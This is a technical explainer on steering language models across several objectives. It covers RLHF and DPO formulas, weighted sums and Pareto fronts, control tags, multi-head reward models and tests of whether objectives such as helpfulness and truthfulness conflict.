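# Steering a language model between several objectives: control tags, reward heads and multi-objective fine-tuning

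## The problem: one model, several objectives and a trade-off to choose

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text so that it can continue a passage plausibly, then train it further so that its responses suit the people who will use it. A response can be helpful, harmless, truthful, brief or funny, and each quality on which somebody scores responses is an *objective*. Objectives often conflict. The most helpful answer to a question about picking locks is a full set of instructions, and the most harmless one is probably a refusal. The operators of a locksmiths' forum and of a homework service for children would want different compromises between the two. Multi-objective alignment is research into ways of letting someone choose that compromise.

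Developers have to choose a trade-off between objectives even when they would rather not. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and acknowledges that the researchers' criteria can conflict, for instance when a user requests something potentially harmful. In training, they put helpfulness to the user first, because anything else required difficult design decisions that they left to later work. In the final evaluation, they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what they really cared about. The model was therefore trained with one set of priorities and tested with another, and it had no setting for moving between them.

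### How a model learns from examples and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of further training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that each token of those responses becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. For InstructGPT, the training set had about 13,000 prompts, and hired labellers wrote many of the responses. Plain SFT trains the model to imitate every response in the data, so a mediocre response does harm unless the prompt includes a label for how good the response is. One kind of control tag, described below, uses such labels.

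A *reward model* is trained on comparisons because comparing two responses is often easier than writing a good one. People rank several responses to the same prompt (four to nine at a time for InstructGPT, which yields 6 to 36 pairs). The reward model, a second network, then learns to give any prompt and response a single number, the reward, so that the responses people preferred tend to get higher rewards. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If one response's reward is two points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

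Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the algorithm maximises, on average over prompts and responses, is

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability of that response under the model in training, π₀ the starting model (normally the one that came out of SFT) and β a positive number. The second term penalizes drift from π₀. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling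 its training data, so a language model that strays too far can collect meaningless high scores. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which that paper introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from a known result: the best possible model for the penalised quantity above gives each response the probability

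π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that term cancels. The comparisons can then train the language model directly, through the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] )

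with y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. Suppose training has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂. With β = 1 the formula then implies that people prefer y₁ 80% of the time. With β = 0.1 it implies only 53%, so clear-cut comparisons go on pushing the model further from its start. The drift penalty has therefore survived inside the loss, a point that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also makes.

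RLHF in this form trains a model to maximize one score per response, and DPO trains it on one preference label per pair of responses. A labeller who marks one response as better has already weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, but the data record only her choice. To make the trade-off adjustable, developers have to score the objectives separately and then decide how to combine the scores.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

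The standard way to combine them uses *preference weights*, non-negative numbers, one per objective, that add up to one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, state the usual formula: multiply each objective's score by its weight and add the results,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

This *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization, is a single reward, so RLHF can maximise it without any other change. The weights reflect the relative importance of each objective only if the scores share a scale. If a score out of 10 and a score out of 100 have equal weights, the first has little effect on the sum.

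The table shows four candidate responses to an example prompt, each scored out of 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The last four columns give the weighted sum at different weightings, with the helpfulness weight listed first and the highest sum in each column in bold.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | 80/20 | 50/50 | 35/65 | 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 4.45 | 3.4 |
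| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.35 | 6.2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | **6.55** | **7.6** |

A is best when the weight on helpfulness is above two thirds, B when it is between three eighths and two thirds, and D when it is below three eighths. C is never best, because it beats B only when the weight is below one third and beats D only when the weight is above two fifths.

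Yet nothing is wrong with response C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) says that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates. All four responses are on the front, because switching from any one to another lowers the score on at least one objective. A fifth response scoring (6, 5) would not be on it, because B scores higher on both objectives. In published comparisons, each point is usually a whole model, placed by its mean scores over many prompts, and the same definition applies.

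When the four responses are plotted with helpfulness along the bottom and harmlessness up the side, C lies slightly behind the straight segment from B to D. Choosing weights sets the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means sliding that line in from the top right until it first touches a point. That point can be A, B or D, but never C, because the line reaches B or D before C whatever its slope. No weighted sum can select an option that lies behind a segment between two others. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. An owner who prefers the mixed site, perhaps to keep two sets of clients content, may have a preference that no pair of prices per kilo can express.

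Other ways of combining scores can select options in dents. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes Tchebycheff scalarization, which starts from an ideal point, here (9, 9), and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. With one third of the weight on helpfulness and two thirds on harmlessness, the largest weighted shortfalls are about 4.7 for A, 2 for B, 1.3 for C and 2.3 for D, so C wins. But taking a maximum puts kinks in the function, which makes gradient-based training converge slowly. Most work on language models uses the weighted sum.

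A model can also get around the dent by choosing between responses at random. If it gives response B 60% of the time and D 40% of the time, it averages 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 on helpfulness and 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 on harmlessness. C scores 5 and 7, so the mixture matches it on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness, although no single reply is a compromise. Roijers and colleagues show that, for any option in a dent, some mixture of options on the straight segments does at least as well on average.

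Whether the average is the right measure depends on who receives the outcomes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases where value comes from average results over many runs from cases where it comes from each single outcome, as it does for a patient who gets one treatment. Suppose an operator requires at least 5 for helpfulness and at least 7 for harmlessness. The mixture meets both requirements on average, but none of its replies does, because B is not harmless enough and D is not helpful enough. C meets both every time. Roijers and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as clinical treatment, flipping a coin may be inappropriate whatever the averages.

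Researchers differ on how much the dent matters for language models. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) calls the limit particularly critical when a model trains on responses it has just generated, because the mapping from parameters to scores is then highly irregular. But a language model samples its responses at random, so it can readily produce mixtures, and by the argument from Roijers and colleagues, a sufficiently flexible model loses nothing in *average* scores by training on weighted sums. Both positions seem right under their own assumptions. A real network may fail to reach the mixtures that the theory allows, and even when it reaches them, a user who needs the compromise reply still doesn't get it.

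With the drift penalty, the formula behind DPO spreads probability over all responses according to their reward. If the starting model gave A, B, C and D equal chances, then with equal weights and β = 1 the trained model would give B 43% of the time, C 26%, and A and D 16% each. With β = 0.1, it would give B over 99% of the time. So C can appear, but in this example no weighting makes it the most likely response.

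It is also hard to predict results from the weights. In the example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.40 to 0.65 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.37 to 0.38 switches the winner from D to B and raises helpfulness from 2 to 7. Hayes and colleagues object to setting the weights in advance partly because the engineer has to guess at the consequences on behalf of the people whose preferences ought to decide. They would rather produce a range of solutions and let those people pick, which also helps when preferences change later.

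### Where the trade-off can enter

A developer can set the balance between objectives, with preference weights or in some other form, in the reward used during training, in the prompt, in the model's parameters, or at the decoding step, when the next token is chosen. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) sort earlier methods into roughly these four groups.

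| Place | What somebody sets | When it can change | What developers train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Weights in the weighted sum | Only by training again | One model per weighting |
| Prompt | A control tag | With every request | One model, on many settings of the tag |
| Parameters | Proportions for mixing trained models | Whenever somebody makes a new mix | Usually one model per objective |
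| Decoding step | Proportions for mixing next-token probabilities | With every request | Usually one model per objective, all running at once |

*Fixed-weight training* puts the weights into the reward, and each model it produces is a *specialist* for one weighting. This is the most direct method, since it trains the model for exactly the chosen balance. But each weighting needs its own training run and its own copy of the model, so covering many balances takes a lot of compute and storage. In steps of ten percentage points, there are 11 weightings of two objectives, 66 of three and 286 of four.

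A *control tag* is text or a special token in the prompt that the model has learned to treat as a setting. It lets one model cover many balances between objectives, and changing a few words changes the balance. Researchers often call this steering, but others use that word for editing a model's internal activations while it runs. Lee and colleagues note that they use the term only for conditioning on a stated preference.

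Mixing parameters needs fewer training runs than fixed-weight training. In Rewarded Soups, the best-known method of this kind, developers train one specialist per objective from the same starting model, then average the specialists' parameters in proportions set by the preference weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter in the new network is 0.8 times its value in one specialist plus 0.2 times its value in the other. Training never scores the mixed network, so the method relies on mixed parameters producing a similar mix of the specialists' behavior. A related design, Panacea, writes the preference weights into an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters that developers train while the base model stays frozen.

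Multi-objective decoding keeps the specialists separate and mixes their next-token probabilities during decoding. The specialists must share a vocabulary, and all of them must run for every token. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* also works during decoding, but it sets the objectives' weights automatically to favour whichever objective is currently doing worst.

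Some designs don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. In *Meta-Aligner*, a small auxiliary network takes the prompt and predicts suitable weights, and another layer turns them into a vector and adds it to the language model's internal state just before the output. The weights never appear as text, and the method doesn't mix specialist models.

### Reward heads, score tags and weight tags

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a small layer that outputs one number. With several objectives, they can give one network several of these small layers, called *reward heads*, each predicting the score for one objective. Reward heads only score text, so adding them doesn't change a chatbot's replies unless developers use the scores to train the chatbot or guide its decoding.

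The word "head" can be confusing because it can also mean an output layer that generates text. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a language model with a shared body and a separate output layer for each objective. DPO trains each layer on comparisons for its objective, and an operator sets the balance by selecting one layer or combining the layers' outputs.

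Unlike reward heads, which score responses, control tags condition generation. The two often appear together because a model can learn what a tag means only if something measures how well each training response fits it. Most systems use a set of reward models or reward heads for this.

Tags come in two kinds, which look alike on the page. A *score tag* requests a level on each objective. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, place theirs after the user's text, so that a prompt might read:

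> How do I get rid of a wasp nest? helpfulness: 1.3, harmlessness: 0.4

Their actual format uses numbered markers instead of the words. They rescale each reward to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a helpfulness score of 1.3 means the response is 1.3 standard deviations more helpful than the average in the data. To build the training data, they score existing responses with reward models and write the scores into the prompts to one decimal place. They then apply supervised fine-tuning. Weak responses are still useful for training because their prompts include their low scores.

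A *weight tag* states how much each objective matters relative to the others and requests no particular level. In the format of Lee and colleagues the same question would become:

> Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How do I get rid of a wasp nest?

The percentages are preference weights, not the share of a reply, or of all replies, that should be harmless. In training, the system draws a set of weights, writes them into the prompt, and rewards the model's response with the sum of its scores, weighted by those values. After training, both kinds of tag work without the reward models.

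A score tag can specify scores that no response achieves, such as (9, 9) in the earlier example, and the model then has to do something else. Whoever writes the tag therefore needs to know the range of each score and which combinations exist. Weight tags avoid this problem because every weighting has a best response, but a weight tag trained on weighted sums can only target responses that maximize one of those sums. No such tag targets C, although a score tag could in principle specify C's scores, (5, 7).

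Translating between preference weights and requested scores also requires a rule. People tend to think about relative importance, so Yang and colleagues let users state preference weights and convert them into requested scores. The obvious conversion treats each weight as the fraction of the score's range at which to set the request. In the example, both scores run from 2 to 9, so equal weights would become a request for (5.5, 5.5), and B scores higher than that on both objectives.

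## Scoring each objective and checking whether the objectives conflict

Adjusting the balance between objectives first requires a way to score each one. A system that measures helpfulness badly will also control it badly, at whatever stage the trade-off is introduced. The scores also let developers check, before any expensive training, whether two objectives conflict.

### One network per objective, or one network with several heads

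The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each objective. Each model can learn from whatever data exist for its objective, and a developer can replace one without changing the others. But every model then has to score every response, which takes a lot of compute in reinforcement learning because there are so many responses to score.

With reward heads, one pass is enough. The body of the network processes the prompt x and the response y and produces a vector h(x, y), usually the last layer's internal state at the end of the response. In the simplest design, the score for objective k is

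s_k(x, y) = v_k · h(x, y) + b_k

Here v_k is a list of numbers as long as h, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Some designs leave out the constant b_k. Training determines v_k and b_k, and normally adjusts the body as well. All the heads use the same vector h, so they differ only in how they weight its entries. If h carries no information about honesty, no head on that body can score honesty.

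NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a large model of this kind, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. NVIDIA built it by replacing the final layer of a language model of about 340 billion parameters with a linear layer that has five outputs: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The new layer's input, the vector h, has 18,432 entries, so the five heads together contain only 92,160 multipliers. Five separate models of that size would have needed five times the memory. The model is now outdated, but in mid-2024 it led RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct on an item if it scores the better response higher, and NVIDIA's model averaged 92.0% over the four main categories.

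The five attributes come from the HelpSteer datasets, in which people rate each response from 0 to 4 on every attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2* how they collected the ratings behind the Nemotron model. About 1,000 annotators took part, and at least three rated each response. The researchers and their contractor discarded roughly half of all annotations during quality control, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the annotators' agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and for complexity. The coherence and complexity heads therefore learned from much less reliable ratings than the other heads, although all five look alike in the architecture.

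The quality of the ratings can matter more than the reward model's design. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model, with the same heads and loss, on two datasets. It scored 66.1% on RewardBench when trained on the original HelpSteer data, which had one annotator per response, and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so better annotation does not explain the whole improvement.

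### Learning from ratings and learning from comparisons

With ratings, developers usually train the heads by regression. If t_k is the average human rating for objective k, the loss for one response is the sum of squared errors,

(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … + (s_K − t_K)²

For comparison data, the training loss is the pairwise loss from the Bradley–Terry model, −log σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), where s(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, and people preferred y₁ to y₂.

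*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) points out that under the pairwise loss, a response that narrowly loses to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible response. Ratings would separate the two, since the narrow loser might have a 3 and the terrible response a 0.

Wang and colleagues add that pairwise scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This doesn't matter when choosing the best of several responses to one prompt. It could be a problem for score tags, because "helpfulness: 1.3" describes the same quality on two different prompts only if their scores share a zero point. Regression ties each score to the rating scale, so it is the more natural choice for score-tagged training data.

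NVIDIA also claims that regression on several attributes is better than pairwise training at distinguishing helpfulness from length. The reasoning is that longer answers are more helpful on average, so a model trained only on which of two answers is better may learn to use length as a shortcut. Training the model to predict verbosity as well should encourage it to represent the two separately.

That may be right, but regression alone has done poorly in smaller models. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 human comparisons, and it scored 64.2% on RewardBench. The same model trained by regression on HelpSteer2 scored 55.8%. Training on 400,000 comparisons raised the first score to 68.2%, while regression on 240,000 responses rated by GPT-4 gave only 50.6%. These tests vary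 the data along with the loss, but so do developers' real choices, because comparisons are cheaper to collect in bulk than careful ratings.

Zhang and colleagues address this by training one model body on comparisons and ratings together. A single overall head learns from comparisons through the pairwise loss, and a set of attribute heads learns from ratings through regression. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, and the two datasets need not share any prompts. In the 40,000-comparison setting, the overall head's score rose from 64.2% to 71.0%, and the attribute heads' average rose from 55.8% to 65.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter body, the attribute average rose from 66.0% to 79.9%.

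Another option is to train the two kinds of reward model separately and average their scores. This requires running two networks, and the weaker one can make the result worse. In a test of choosing the best of up to 405 responses, the averaged pair did worse than the comparison-trained model alone, and the jointly trained model did better than both.

RewardBench, however, measures agreement with overall preference, while a system with an adjustable trade-off needs each head to score its own objective accurately. A model could do well on one and poorly on the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a fairly high average score across the attribute heads. This helps with ranking responses but may be partly a drawback for control, because heads that all lean towards overall quality provide less information about the differences between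 objectives.

### Turning several scores into one

Suppose response A scores 3.2 on helpfulness and 2.0 on verbosity, and response B scores 3.4 on both. If the developer ignores verbosity, B wins by 3.4 to 3.2. If the developer gives verbosity a weight of −0.4, A gets 3.2 − 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.40 and B gets 3.4 − 0.4 × 3.4 = 2.04, so A wins. A wins whenever the penalty on verbosity is larger than 1/7.

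Preference weights in the sense used so far can't be negative, but a negative weight on verbosity is easy to convert into a positive weight on brevity. If brevity is defined as 4 minus verbosity, A scores 2.0 on brevity and B scores 0.6. Weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.4 on brevity then give the same ranking. Dividing both weights by 1.4 makes them add up to one, with about 71% on helpfulness and 29% on brevity. A plain average of the original helpfulness and verbosity scores would instead reward verbosity and put B ahead by 3.4 to 2.6.

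Choosing sensible weights can matter as much as training better heads. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% on RewardBench with a plain average of its attribute heads. A model with the same starting point and the same listed training data scored 89.0% with learned weights. They present the second result as a win for a 7B model over a 70B one, but the margin was 0.2 points and the smaller model had also been trained on 40,000 extra comparisons.

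Equally weighted scores can also differ in influence, even when every score runs from 0 to 4. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness but 0.65 for coherence, because nearly all the responses were coherent (mean 3.64). A typical difference in coherence therefore moves the weighted sum about half as far as a typical difference in helpfulness. Rescaling each score to the same spread, as Yang and colleagues do for their score tags, corrects this but also magnifies any noise in the narrower score.

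The simplest weights are fixed ones that developers choose by hand or by search. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* that searching on the evaluation benchmark itself will inflate the result.

A *gating network* computes new weights for every prompt. The best-known example is ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024. As Dorka describes the method, developers first train the attribute heads by regression and freeze them. They then train the gate with the pairwise loss on ordinary comparisons, so that it learns which weights best reproduce people's overall choices. Because the gate's input is the prompt without the response, it can put more weight on correctness for a tax question than for a bedtime story, but it can't favour whichever attribute makes a particular response look good.

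Zhang and colleagues put ArmoRM's training data at 585,400 rated examples for the heads and about a million for the gate. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4% with 20,000 rated examples and 80,000 comparisons. But a gate of this sort automatically sets the balance between objectives to match the one annotators tended to strike on similar prompts. If operators or users are to set the balance, the system has to take the separate scores before the gate combines them.

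Dorka's own method keeps the gate but replaces each attribute's single score with a distribution. This distinguishes a response that half the raters love and half detest from one that everybody finds passable. The method scored 91.2% on RewardBench, slightly above ArmoRM's 90.8%. The distribution may be more useful in training, where a developer can penalize responses with a long tail of low scores.

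### Weights from the spread of the ratings

Li and colleagues propose a cheaper scheme, ENCORE, which sets fixed weights without any further training. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses from two public safety datasets against ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they computed how often its rating picked the response that people had preferred. They also computed the entropy of its ratings,

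H_k = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of responses that received a given rating and the sum runs over all the ratings that occur. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. Rules with higher entropy turned out to be less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

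w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ)

with τ = 2 by default. Take two rules, one with ratings spread evenly over five levels (an entropy of 1.61) and one that puts 90% of responses on one level and 10% on another (0.33). The first gets 34% of the weight and the second 66%. A very large τ makes the weights equal, and a very small one gives nearly everything to the rule with the lowest entropy.

ENCORE scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for the same heads with equal weights and 86.0% with a learned gate. A single-head model with the same starting point, trained on comparisons, scored 82.7%. Most of the gain over equal weights comes from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other four changed by two points or less.

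The theory behind the scheme is weaker than the correlation. Li and colleagues prove that a rule whose ratings have nothing to do with people's preferences will get almost no weight in training. They treat maximum entropy as if it implied such a rule, but a perfect judge of responses that really are evenly spread from terrible to excellent would also have maximum entropy. A head that gives every response the same rating can't rank anything, yet ENCORE would give it the largest weight. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely from a capable model, and in their data the correlation held with a different rating model and with twenty rules.

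Entropy indicates at best how reliable a score is, whereas preference weights represent how much somebody cares about an objective. It seems reasonable to use entropy weights to combine ten noisy indicators of safety. But if the same formula set the balance between safety and helpfulness, that balance would depend on arbitrary features of the rating scale.

### Joint training and the size of the head

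Whether the heads and the combined score should be trained together is a separate design choice, and Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three answers. Their system deals with questions about images, and its reward model is built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and also chose a pair of weights to suit the question, from all the weight on helpfulness to an even split and beyond. The researchers then trained three designs to reproduce the resulting weighted score:

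- The *single* design has one head that predicts the weighted score directly.
- The *sequential* design first trains heads for helpfulness and harmlessness and freezes them. A small network then learns to turn their outputs into the weighted score.
- The *parallel* design trains the two objective heads and a head for the weighted score at the same time, with regression on all three outputs and a pairwise loss on the weighted one.

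The table gives the percentage of pairs that each design ranked correctly when the labelled scores differed by at least 2.

| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

Wen and colleagues attribute the hierarchy to joint learning, in which each head's training improves the vector that the others use, and to errors in the frozen heads, which carry over into the sequential design's final score. The size of the gaps suggests that the sequential design's last network also lacks information it needs. The parallel design is only 2 to 5 points better on the individual objectives but almost 11 points better on the weighted score. The correct weights depend on the question, but as far as the description goes, the last network receives only the two scores. ArmoRM also trains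 in stages, but its gate gets the prompt, so the result doesn't show that staged training is bad in general.

The test was also easy, because GPT-4o labeled both the training and the validation data, and pairs with close scores were left out. The 96.3% accuracy shows that the parallel design imitates GPT-4o's weighting well, but people might weigh the same responses differently.

Zhang et al. and Wen et al. also offer proofs that joint training lowers the error of the scores. These proofs describe the limit of infinite data, so the measured improvements are stronger evidence for the claim.

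Developers can also freeze the body and train only the heads. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for questions that a peer reviewer might ask about a research paper. It has separate heads for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper's content, on top of a frozen language model with 20 billion parameters. Experts labelled 572 question-paper pairs yes or no on each objective. Using the internal states of the last 50 tokens, heads that were small ordinary neural networks averaged 65% accuracy, and heads with their own attention layers averaged 72%. Training the body as well added only one or two percentage points.

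So a richer head can make up for a body that wasn't trained for the task, and training took under half an hour on one graphics card. With so few labels, though, a difference of a few points may be noise, and the comparison included no purely linear head. When Sharma and colleagues trained a language model against these reward scores, which were 72% accurate, human raters gave its questions an average of 0.66 out of 3, below the 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and the 1.57 for questions from real reviewers.

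### Heads that measure the same thing

Two reward heads with different names can measure nearly the same thing. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between human ratings for helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because, once nearly every response is coherent, helpfulness depends largely on getting the facts right. With a correlation this high, a developer who puts 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 40% on correctness is close to putting 80% on one quality, and shifting weight between them will hardly change the ranking of responses. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is only 0.06, so a verbosity head trained on these ratings can learn something that a helpfulness head doesn't.

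Length can make separate objectives look alike. Suppose raters tend to give longer responses higher marks on everything. The helpfulness score is then roughly q₁ + cL and the honesty score q₂ + cL, where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities that the developer wanted to measure, L is length and c is the size of the bias. With weights w and 1 − w the weighted sum is

w·q₁ + (1 − w)·q₂ + cL

The length term does not depend on the weights, so training will push responses to become longer however helpfulness and honesty are balanced.

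A verbosity head with a negative weight, as in the example of responses A and B, can offset the bias if the head tracks length accurately, but this may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier method that learns one reward for quality and another for length. When they used it to train a language model on prompts unlike those in the reward model's own training data, the responses got worse, as scored by a stronger reward model.

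### A check to run before building a control

If two objectives don't conflict, one well-trained model can serve both, and there is no trade-off to adjust. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested two measurements to see whether developers can tell if objectives conflict before any multi-objective training.

The *conflict rate* is the share of response pairs in the preference data for which the two objectives favour different responses. Both responses in a pair must answer the same prompt, and pairs tied on either objective are left out. Response B above scores higher than A on both helpfulness and verbosity, so for this pair helpfulness conflicts with brevity but not with verbosity.

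The *score correlation* measures whether responses that score well on one objective also tend to score well on the other. A model that has had only supervised fine-tuning writes one response to each of 400 prompts, a reward model scores every response on both objectives, and the score correlation is the correlation between the two lists of scores.

Tsoi and Dönmez then used a two-objective variant of DPO to train a series of specialists, at five or six weightings, for each of seven pairs of objectives. The first objective was always helpfulness. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer responses and once towards shorter ones, which makes eight settings. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, which has human ratings, and three from UltraFeedback, which has ratings by GPT-4. They scored the results with ArmoRM and compared them with those of the model before this last stage of training.

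The last column of the table compares mean scores after Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated all the models' responses with a restriction on repetition.

| Second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both objectives improved | Mean scores with repetition restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.981 | 0.027 | All | Both higher at all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.911 | 0.067 | All | Both higher at all |
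| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.095 | 0.202 | 2 of 5 | Both higher at all |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.162 | 0.226 | 1 of 6 | Both higher at all |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.162 | 0.774 | None | One better, one worse at all |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.879 | 0.164 | None | Both higher at all |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.854 | 0.181 | None | Both higher at all, honesty barely |
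| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.810 | 0.192 | None | Helpfulness higher, truthfulness lower at all |

The prediction held for correctness. With only 10% of the weight on helpfulness, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702. This agreement may partly reflect how the two were measured. Their correlation of 0.981 could mean that correct responses are also helpful, or that ArmoRM's scores hardly distinguish the two. In either case, there would be little point in making the balance between them adjustable.

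Concision traded off cleanly against helpfulness. With 10% of the weight on helpfulness, responses averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness; with 80%, they averaged 217 words and scored 0.696. The correlation of 0.162 wrongly suggested that the two objectives were mildly compatible. The conflict rate of 0.774 correctly indicated a conflict, as the more helpful response was also the wordier one in about three quarters of the pairs.

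ArmoRM's verbosity score also doesn't simply track word count. At a helpfulness weight of 0.6, the responses averaged 125 words, compared with 202 for the reference model, but their verbosity score was slightly higher. A few very long responses may have inflated the reference model's average length.

### Why the prediction failed on UltraFeedback

The three UltraFeedback pairs had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, so both objectives should have improved. Instead, the second objective got worse at every weighting. When helpfulness was paired with honesty or instruction-following, it also fell below the reference at every weighting. The models in these two pairs got worse at both objectives, whereas a trade-off between conflicting objectives would have raised one while lowering the other.

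The responses had become extremely long. In the honesty pair, with 10% of the weight on helpfulness, they averaged 897 words, compared with 234 for the reference model. About 97% contained a repeated 4-gram (a sequence of four words or tokens), up from 48%. Tsoi and Dönmez used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and easily gets a small model stuck in a loop. They suggest that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback follow length more closely than HelpSteer's human ratings do, and that HelpSteer benefits from rating verbosity separately. If so, this is the length bias from the formula above. Training on those ratings would favour longer responses at every weighting, and greedy decoding would let them keep going.

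To test this, they generated the responses again from the same trained models, with a penalty on tokens that had already occurred and a ban on repeating any 4-gram. Average length fell by roughly half or more on both datasets. On HelpSteer, the scores changed by at most 0.036 for any pair. On UltraFeedback, scores on both objectives rose by between 0.10 and 0.15. For the honesty model just described, helpfulness rose from 0.391 to 0.544 and honesty from 0.394 to 0.553, while the reference model stayed at about 0.44 for helpfulness and 0.535 for honesty.

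Two of the three UltraFeedback pairs now match the prediction, at least on mean scores. The gain in honesty over the reference is under 0.02, and Tsoi and Dönmez didn't count differences of about that size as improvements elsewhere. Truthfulness remains below the reference at every weighting, and falls from 0.574 to 0.543 as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.8. There may be a real but small conflict between truthfulness and helpfulness.

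Tsoi and Dönmez are cautious about the cause because the second round of responses differed in wording and content as well as length, and ArmoRM scored both rounds. The first-round scores could be low because the responses were bad or because ArmoRM, which was also trained on data that include HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, penalizes repetition too heavily. Distinguishing these explanations would require human judges or a reward model not used in training.

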